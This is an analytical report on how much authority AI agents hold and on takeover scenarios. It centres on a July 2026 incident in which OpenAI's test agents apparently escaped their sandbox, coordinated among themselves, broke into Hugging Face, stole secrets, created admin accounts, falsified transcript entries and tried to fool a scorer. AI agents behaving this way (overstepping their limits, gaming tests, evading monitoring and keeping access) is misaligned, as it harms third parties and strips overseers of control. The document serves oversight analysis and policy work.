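The entry about July refers to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's response tested revocation. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models made up about 85 percent of the drop. A company can therefore restrict one model without stopping its research if its other models are good enough. Researchers will also quickly move their work to whatever the restriction doesn't cover.

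Revoking an agent's permissions will become harder if staff forget how to work without agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. CISA warned power companies about the same loss of skill, but a company that sells AI has less reason to preserve manual work, and its competitors would gain if it slowed down.

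Anthropic plans to address part of the oversight problem by embedding outside evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. They would catch a company that misreported its figures, but if they relied only on its records, they would have much more trouble with an AI that could alter those records, as U3 does.

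### Which steps of *AI 2027* have already happened

| Step in *AI 2027* | Present counterpart |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code, and people give high-level direction | Largely, at Anthropic, though people ordinarily still review the code |
| AI systems check the work of other AI systems | Yes, at Anthropic |
| AI leads the research behind its successor | In part; Claude leads about a quarter of the work, under supervision |
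| Managers rely on AI to allocate resources | Little sign of it in OpenAI's usage figures |
| AI runs daily operations and company security | No; help with individual incidents comes closest |
| AI designs and subverts the system that monitors it | No known case; agents do research on supervision |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 the security job in September 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher six months after that date. Such a researcher would not need the security job. It could propose experiments and analyse results without any control over user accounts, logs or the rules for merging code, which its developer could keep in separate systems.

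Keeping them separate will slow the work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A company under that pressure might let agents merge routine changes first, then changes to internal tools, and eventually changes to the software that controls access. It could end up close to OpenBrain's position without deciding to put an AI in charge of security.

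## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: acting beyond granted authority

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had less authority than the coding agents that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use. OpenAI had given each of the Hugging Face agents one hacking exercise to complete in a closed test environment, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

Two reports published on 26 August describe the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to the end of July, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after six days on OpenAI's premises, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says it marked every removal that mattered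 to its conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. The investigators admit that it made mistakes and could have misled them. Their investigation did not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July, so the evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### What happened, and when

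The exercise, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service inside OpenAI's network. They found ways to use this service to leave each other messages and to get out of their restricted environment.

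| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents in a test gain administrative control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–6 July | The service crashes late on 4 July under the agents' activity; over the next two days, staff discover the takeover, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild the service |
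| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI's staff to start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks new tests |
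| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model and its relatives |

The log in OpenAI's report records a connection at 00:06 on 8 July. The report also describes an agent getting past the network controls late on 9 July, which could be read as the start of the escape, but the logged connection was earlier. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July but only worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so either date could be given as the date of discovery.

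The agents therefore had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that ended the tests, and they had first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers eight days before that alert. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. When staff rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service went online.

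### What the agents reached and what they never held

Each agent was supposed to attack one target program using one specified flaw. OpenAI had not given it permission to work with other agents or to touch anyone else's systems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They gained administrator-equivalent rights over one group of connected machines and created a privileged program in another. They reached this level of access less than 13 hours after their first command on one server. They also took credentials for internal systems, including the company's private network and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories.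 One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the proposal was closed without being merged.

The agents got further into OpenAI's systems than the test environment was meant to allow. They regained administrative control of the package service on 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over the cloud cluster that ran the service and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents had also replaced a trusted file in the package service with their own. Other test machines could have run the replacement automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In Joshua Clymer's scenario, U3 uses a similar route to seize data centres.

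The agents did not have fleet-wide control of either company. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products. Neither report describes the agents obtaining model weights, which they would have needed to run copies of themselves elsewhere. They also had no power over the people who could shut them down. Once OpenAI's staff decided to act, they stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The stolen monitoring credentials might have made this harder, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent using them.

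It is less clear whether the agents had persistent access. Their access depended on flaws and credentials that OpenAI could remove, but some of it outlasted the agents that first gained it. The agents that regained control of the package service on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found material from earlier agents and used it to create new administrator credentials. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't fully revoke its access if a later agent can use what it left behind.

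Hugging Face's lockout of the remaining agents on 13 July was also less impressive than it looks, because the attack's main coordinators had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them.

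### Why they did it

OpenAI's report describes the intrusion as cheating, in which agents looked for the solutions to their tasks online. METR thinks most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

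METR had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 percent for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives are often hard to separate. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither report describes a long-term plan to seize power like those of Agent-4 or U3.

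The behaviour is still relevant to takeover scenarios. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any goal. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

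Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

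AI companies already rely on some agents to monitor others, so this silence is a bad sign. A dedicated monitor might behave differently, since nobody had asked these agents to report on each other and some saw no way to reach a human. But a company can't assume that one well-behaved agent among hundreds will report the others.

### The six questions

| | What OpenAI had granted | What the agents had at their furthest |
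|---|---|---|
| Reach | One test machine and one target program for each agent, plus a shared package service | Parts of two companies' systems, and accounts or programs belonging to users of other services |
| Level of authority | Acts alone within the test | Changes some of its own limits, as an administrator of the package service |
| Duration | Until the test ends, several days for some agents | Until staff removed the access; keys left behind could serve later agents |
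| Who can revoke it | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each for its own systems |
| Control over its own monitoring | None | Could falsify some new entries in its transcript; held credentials for a monitoring tool |
| Origin | Granted | Taken |

The entry on transcripts refers to a trick that made a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found it in about 7 percent of the transcripts, in small tests that were easy to spot. The agents apparently failed to change earlier transcript entries, at least until 13 July. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, but human investigators later read the same transcripts.

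OpenAI also claims that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its models attacked infrastructure more than 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This is encouraging, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the intrusion. In July, however, OpenAI was relying on technical barriers that should have held however the models behaved, and those barriers failed because their software had flaws that nobody had found.

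### How long it took to stop them

OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The agents kept working during those hours and, according to the log, stole the 956 secrets then. A capable team with full rights over its own machines was therefore too slow to prevent serious further damage, even though its monitoring had worked. The team took until 29 July to find and shut down the last known version of the main model's family.

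OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. Monitoring also wasn't the only problem, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

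### The pauses in training

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The disruption seems to have been manageable, since other models used most of the computing power that OpenAI's restrictions on Astra freed in August.

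Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which is probably when the company announced it.

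OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used, and it now trains its most capable models without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

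In *AI 2027*, a committee keeps using Agent-4 because a rival is two months behind. OpenAI stopped using its best models under comparable competitive pressure, which suggests that real companies may be more willing to pause. But losing 11 days is much less serious than losing a two-month lead, and OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed. The pauses also mostly interrupted its own research, so they are weak evidence of whether a government or a power company could switch off agents that its daily work depended on.

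Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model is easier than revoking its authority later, because no customer has yet built anything that relies on it.

### Other incidents, found late

Companies and their victims learned of several other incidents only after weeks or months. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon reports that some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information, and that others reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic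 disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of the delay may have come between discovery and disclosure, but either way the affected organisations had less chance to protect themselves. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Testing the off switch first

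In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations give AI agents no access to their systems until the agents pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The drill has to test agents as a team, because the July agents did things together that tests of single agents could have missed.

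The requirement to check access is the most valuable part. An agent that answers "stopped" may still have working tools, and a misaligned AI that wanted to be deployed would have a strong reason to stop when told to during a drill. If the organisation withdraws the agents' accounts and then confirms that the accounts no longer work, the result depends much less on the agents' cooperation.

A drill would also need to cover what the agents leave behind. In July, that included administrator accounts, copied keys and files stored on other companies' services, any of which could have let another agent resume the work. An organisation can test for this by giving the agents realistic credentials during the drill and checking afterwards whether a new agent could still use them.

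The stand-down drill doesn't help an organisation decide when to order agents to stop. Nobody told the July agents to stop until 19 July, so OpenAI could have passed the drill in June and the agents could still have got into Hugging Face. The drill would probably have helped more on 19 July, because OpenAI would already have known how many hours it needed to stop a test.

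## The cases compared

The table below compares the two takeover scenarios, the five sets of plans and the July intrusion. Power grids and armed forces have separate rows because their rules differ so much. The scenario rows show each AI late in its story, when it already controls a great deal.

| Case | Reach | Level of authority | Duration | Who can revoke it | Control over its own monitoring | Origin |
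|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, mid-2028 | All of one company's computing power; army and industry follow | Needs approval for major decisions, and almost always gets it | No end date | Company and government, on paper | Complete | Granted, accumulated and taken |
| Clymer's story, mid-2026 | One company's data centres, data centres in other states, hidden clusters | Changes its own limits | Months to remove at the company; no clear end elsewhere | Nobody, for all copies | Decides what staff see | Taken, through granted access |
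| Telecom networks, Level 4 | Chosen jobs in one network | Acts alone within limits | No time limit | The operator's engineers | Not covered by the scale | Granted, job by job |
| Cloud operations agents | One customer's cloud accounts | Acts with approval (AWS) or alone (Azure, if the customer chooses) | Roles stand; some credentials expire | The customer's administrators | Very little (AWS); depends on permissions (Azure) | Granted, then accumulates |
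| Power grids | One device, plant or control room | Mostly recommends | No time limit | The utility, if staff can still work without AI | Official advice favours separate logs | Granted, and accumulates through purchases |
| US armed forces | Many separate weapons and command systems | Recommends targets; some weapons act alone once activated | One mission for most weapons; no limit for command software | Commanders, if they can reach the system | Not public | Granted |
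| UAE government | Half of federal operations and services | Mostly supports staff; may act alone in low-risk services | Not stated | Nobody named | Logs go to a control tower; who can change them is unknown | Granted |
| AI companies | One company's code and experiments | Acts alone within limits | Permissions may outlast tasks | The company | AI reviews code and has probably written some monitoring software | Granted, probably accumulating |
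| July intrusion | Parts of two companies' systems | Changed some of its own limits | Until staff removed the access; leftover keys could serve later agents | Each company, for its own systems | Could falsify some new transcript entries | Taken |

Scenarios and plans differ most on whether the AI controls its own monitoring. Agent-5 and U3 decide what their overseers see, and no operator proposes to allow that. However, few operators have published a firm answer to the question. AWS comes closest, because its agent can't alter its own journal. An operator that has never decided who may edit an agent's logs could easily give the agent that power as part of a broader permission.

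The difference in who can revoke the authority is harder to judge from documents. People keep the right to shut down Agent-5 in *AI 2027* and U3 in Clymer's story, but the officials in *AI 2027* no longer want to use it, and the managers in Clymer's story don't know that they need to. An operator can name the person who can shut a system down, but that doesn't establish whether this person will notice a problem in time or accept the consequences of a shutdown.

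A system's level of authority is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A regulator who checked only whether a human was in the loop would worry more about a Level 4 telecom system than about Agent-5.

The scenarios and the operators' plans hardly differ in how long an agent's authority lasts. Almost nothing in the plans expires, apart from most weapons' missions and AWS's temporary credentials, so an agent keeps its authority until somebody revokes it. If operators set an end date, the agent would lose its authority unless somebody renewed it, so an operator that forgot about the agent would be safer than it is today.

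Nearly every grant limits AI control to one organisation. The UAE plan extends furthest, but its agents mostly assist staff. How reassuring these limits are depends on how much reach a takeover needs.

### How much control a takeover needs

Takeover stories tend to end with an AI in command of machines in every sector, which can make such command look like a requirement. In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of what an AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they found that the AI would need four things:

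- the objective of causing extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical equipment
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

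Only the link to cyber-physical systems is directly a matter of authority, because an operator can grant or refuse it. Operating without maintainers is partly a matter of authority, because the AI would need control of the power plants and data centres that keep it running. But it would also need robots that can do the work, which is a capability. Persuasion is a capability that an AI can use to gain authority, as when Agent-5 convinces generals to deploy it faster. The AI's objective is not a matter of authority, so an operator can't remove it by withholding permissions.

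None of these scenarios requires control of every machine. In the climate scenario, the AI would need deep control of one industry to direct the production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases and hide this from inspectors. A nuclear attack would require control of a few launch systems, although Vermeer thinks that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably still leave survivors.

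Extinction is also a harder goal than takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, citing the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. The objection is sound, but the surrender depended on a believable threat. A German army was already in the Netherlands, and Germany could have bombed other cities. An AI would need some comparable means of force, though part of one country's armed forces might be enough, as Forethought argues about coups.

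Wide control probably matters more for keeping power than for seizing it. An AI that had killed its workers would need to run energy, transport, chip production and repairs itself, while one that ruled through people could leave most machines to the staff who already operate them.

An AI could also gain control of physical machines faster than operators' current grants of control suggest. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly. An AI trying to take over those robots would gain more from access to the manufacturer's update channel than from control of any single robot.

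RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents had spread through the world's digital infrastructure, including robots, drones and the controls of water and power supplies. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down the compromised systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

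The exercise's designers chose how far the agents had spread, so it is not evidence that real agents could spread that far. It is better evidence that nobody has a list of all the agents, though each operator may be able to switch off its own.

### Twenty operators and one model

Separate, limited grants of authority could add up to wide control if the same model held them all and went wrong everywhere at once. Suppose twenty phone networks, utilities and ministries each use an AI agent with limited authority. In an emergency, all twenty need to withdraw that authority quickly, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing to do so in time. Both the scenario and the 5 percent are invented.

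If twenty operators each have a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one operator defeats them all, the chance is 5 percent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases (20 × 0.05).

The middle column below adds a mixed case. In 1 percent of emergencies, a shared cause defeats all twenty operators. In the rest, each operator fails independently at a rate slightly below 5 percent, which keeps its total risk at 5 percent.

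| | Independent | Shared cause in 1% of emergencies | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator fails | 36% | 43% | 95% |
| Five or more fail | 0.3% | 1.1% | 5% |
| All twenty fail | about 10⁻²⁶ | 1% | 5% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shared cause can matter even when it accounts for little of the risk. In the mixed case, it causes only a fifth of each operator's failures but raises the chance of a total failure from effectively zero to 1 percent.

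Correlation is also easy to miss. Perfectly correlated operators usually do better than independent ones, since they get through 95 percent of emergencies without any failures. An auditor who examined operators one at a time would find a 5 percent risk at each of them in all three columns. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes the same argument about banks. Supervisors traditionally check how one firm uses its models, but when many firms share a model, they share a risk that adding more agents doesn't reduce.

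### What would make failures coincide

An operator can fail because its staff notice a problem too late, can't agree what to do, or find that the off switch doesn't work. Sharing a model mainly makes the operators' agents more likely to misbehave at the same time. For the operators themselves to fail together, they would need to have more in common, such as the same model monitoring the agents, the same access software, or an update that reached them all on the same day. Staggered updates, different permissions and staff who can still do the work by hand would make the failures more independent.

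*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt or unusual situation can trigger every agent built on the same model. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, so a company that uses several copies to check each other may gain very little.

Experiments support this for copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents that used the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Ten such agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. It also gives about 1.4 for twenty agents, and it stays below 1.5 however many are added.

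Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

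They also ran a hiring simulation that resembles the case of the twenty operators. Twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation around 20 percent got none. The gap overstates the shared error, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants really were a poor fit.

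*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But it measures error as the gap between forecast and outcome, so any two sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens.

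In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including some from 2026, and corrected for this kind of effect. Their score is 0 when two models share no more wrong answers than expected, given how often other models choose each wrong answer, and 1 when they share as many as possible. They estimated how similar two models were by how much better a program could compress their text together than separately. The score averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the most different.

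These numbers are much lower, so using different models does give some protection. The correction is fair for comparing models, but it excludes some errors that operators should worry about, because a problem that most models get wrong would affect most operators. The experiments are evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes, but none of them gave a model working permissions over a real system, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse of authority.

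In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared algorithms are a problem in general. They reject the quick comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest, and they doubt that one shared algorithm would shut more people out of jobs or loans. Their argument concerns decisions about individuals. The farming comparison suits the twenty operators better, because the danger for them is a total failure.

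### How few suppliers there are

A few companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what companies spend on using models through their own software, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* (2026) put Anthropic at 31.4 percent and OpenAI at 29.0 percent of worldwide language-model revenue in the first quarter. Those shares are less concentrated, but the same two companies lead.

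If the twenty operators chose suppliers in Menlo's proportions, about eleven would use Anthropic, six OpenAI and two Google. A fault in one supplier's models would then affect at most about half of them, unless its rivals' models had the same fault. But spending is only a rough guide to which suppliers organisations use. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that these are mostly venture-backed companies in tech, finance and technical services. Utilities and ministries may choose differently.

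The same data suggest that many firms could fall back on another supplier. Kharazian tracks the spending of American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least half of the firms paying for AI must have paid both. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* adds that companies are finding it easier to switch between models. For a real fallback, an operator would also need to connect the second model to its systems and test it in advance.

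According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named reliance on a few model and infrastructure providers as a possible source of systemic risk to the financial system. Britain already has a regime for outside suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and the paper predicts that regulators will bring major AI and cloud providers under it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally of a single point of failure.

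A common supplier can also shut down many customers' agents at once if they run on its computers, as FedAI might for the UAE's ministries if it hosts all twenty agents. It couldn't shut down open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Menlo Ventures puts open models at 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of usage. A shutdown would also fail if the supplier were reluctant to cut off its customers, or if an AI had taken control of the supplier, as U3 does.

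### Why a shared fault is not a takeover

Even if all twenty agents failed at once, they would not necessarily be working together. When CrowdStrike's file crashed computers, nobody gained control of them. A common flaw might make twenty agents approve forged documents or switch off healthy equipment, and the damage could be terrible, but the agents wouldn't be pursuing a plan. This is a strong reason not to treat the 5 percent in the example as the chance of a takeover.

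Shared faults can grow worse without any plan. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets, where similar agents change the conditions they all react to, so their errors build up over time. Phone networks and power grids depend on each other in a similar way. This could lead to a breakdown, but it wouldn't give any agent control.

Unlike agents that only share a fault, agents that coordinate could choose when to act and behave well until all of them were ready. They could divide the work, with one keeping the power on while another delayed the engineers' messages. They could also restore each other's access after an operator revoked it. In the example, such help would raise each operator's chance of failure well above 5 percent.

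The agents in the July intrusion did some of this, but they all ran in one company's test environment and could write to a shared service. Agents at twenty separate operators would first need a way to communicate with each other, and operators can make that difficult by restricting where agents can write and checking what they write there.

Copies of one model might need less communication than people would to coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes agents that choose alike by default from agents that match each other's choices because they gain from it. Even with no reward for agreeing, language models made much more uniform choices than people did. If copies shared a harmful goal, each might guess what the others would do and react to the same public event. However, picking the same option in a simple game is far easier than carrying out different parts of a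 plan without talking.

The coordination could also come from outside the agents. An attacker who found a prompt that worked on all twenty could choose when to use it, even if the agents had no goals of their own. The supplier has a more direct route, because an update to its model could reach every agent that runs on it. An AI that controlled the supplier could use such an update to replace all twenty agents with copies that shared its goals, and each operator's records would still show one agent with limited permissions.

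## Whether and when granted authority could reach what the scenarios assume

Operators in every sector compared here plan to give AI more authority than it has now, but most of their plans grant far less than the takeover scenarios assume. Some researchers expect competition to gradually remove the remaining limits, while others expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and keep limits because they work.

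### Why people might hand control over willingly

Duncan Sabien's essay *Takeover Not Required*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as one author's view, makes the most direct case that people will grant AI as much control as the scenarios assume. Sabien argues that people will give a powerful AI control of systems like the power grid and the financial system because it does the work better, so it won't need to seize them. Sabien adds that people will probably miss any chance to take that control back.

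Sabien starts from what companies already do. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly developers would isolate their most advanced models. Developers now routinely let models write and run code, often with only nominal supervision, and customers rush to connect them to tools and databases. Both do so because it is profitable. In 2016, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and Sabien expects savings like that to become the minimum standard.

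Organisations also tend to choose the best AI they can afford and to switch when a better one appears. Sabien concludes that the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy, because it would be the best available at most tasks.

He describes the rush accurately for coding tools, but some vendors have been more careful. AWS, for example, still requires a person to approve each change its operations agent makes.

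### The two trading firms

Sabien illustrates the competitive pressure with two investment firms that use equally good AI for day trading. One firm has a team study each recommendation before anyone acts on it, by asking the AI to explain itself, examining its code and running simulations. The other firm follows the AI blindly. Sabien argues that if the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm will make much more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

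The result depends heavily on the word "reliably", because an AI can beat human traders on average and still make a rare, enormous mistake. In an invented example, the checking firm makes 100 trades a day, the trusting firm makes 1,000, and each trade earns 100 dollars on average. The trusting firm then earns 90,000 dollars a day more, but on one day in a thousand its AI makes a mistake that a reviewer would have caught.

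| Loss from one uncaught mistake | Average cost per day | Firm that earns more on average |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10,000 | Trusting, by $80,000 a day |
| $90 million | $90,000 | Neither |
| $200 million | $200,000 | Checking, by $110,000 a day |

Large losses can therefore reverse Sabien's result, but perhaps too late to help the checking firm. The trusting firm has a 78 percent chance of getting through its first year, about 250 trading days, without a mistake. Until a mistake happened, it would look like the better business, and investors might leave the checking firm.

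Liability helps by making a firm pay for harm to others, but no firm can pay more than it has. If the trusting firm owns 50 million dollars, a 200-million-dollar mistake costs it only 50 million, or 50,000 dollars a day on average. Its owners would still profit from not checking, while creditors and other traders bore the rest of the loss. Requiring the firm to hold more capital or buy insurance would work better.

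Regulation can also change the choice that the two firms face. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who disagree with Sabien about most of this, point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. They don't require anyone to read individual trades.

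That suggests a kind of firm that Sabien leaves out, one that could trade nearly as fast as the trusting firm but cap how much the AI may bet, stop automatically when losses reach a set level, and keep its records where the AI can't change them. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid huge losses, which he could do because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. Spinellis says in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to people in many respects, and that the person in charge should give the agent only the authority it needs and remain accountable. But an agent can make thousands of changes before a person has finished one, so the limits have to work automatically.

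Competition would probably lead firms to stop having a person read every trade, but not to remove the caps. However, caps protect a firm much better against mistakes than against a misaligned AI, which could trade profitably within them for years while the firm came to depend on it.

Trading is also an unusually favourable example for Sabien, because speed is profitable and the results are known within a day, whereas customers of a power grid can't easily switch to a faster one. AI companies are more like the two firms, because their lead over competitors is short and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in their work.

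### Why withdrawal might become too costly

Sabien accepts that people could physically shut down servers or even power grids, but doubts that they would agree to do it in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Shutting down a dangerous AI might require several countries to accept a much longer disruption because of a threat that many people didn't believe in.

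Removing AI also does more harm as the AI improves. In Sabien's example, a hospital that adopts AI saves 200 lives a week instead of 100. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level that everyone recently accepted, but by then it would mean letting 100 more patients die every week.

Sabien adds that nothing like an off switch exists for advanced AI. Members of the US House of Representatives proposed one in July 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Behind the kill switch bill* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the OpenAI cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion motivated the bill. However, the bill excludes structured testing, so its powers might not have applied to that evaluation. Panellists on the ChinaTalk podcast asked who at the Department of Homeland Security would operate the switch.

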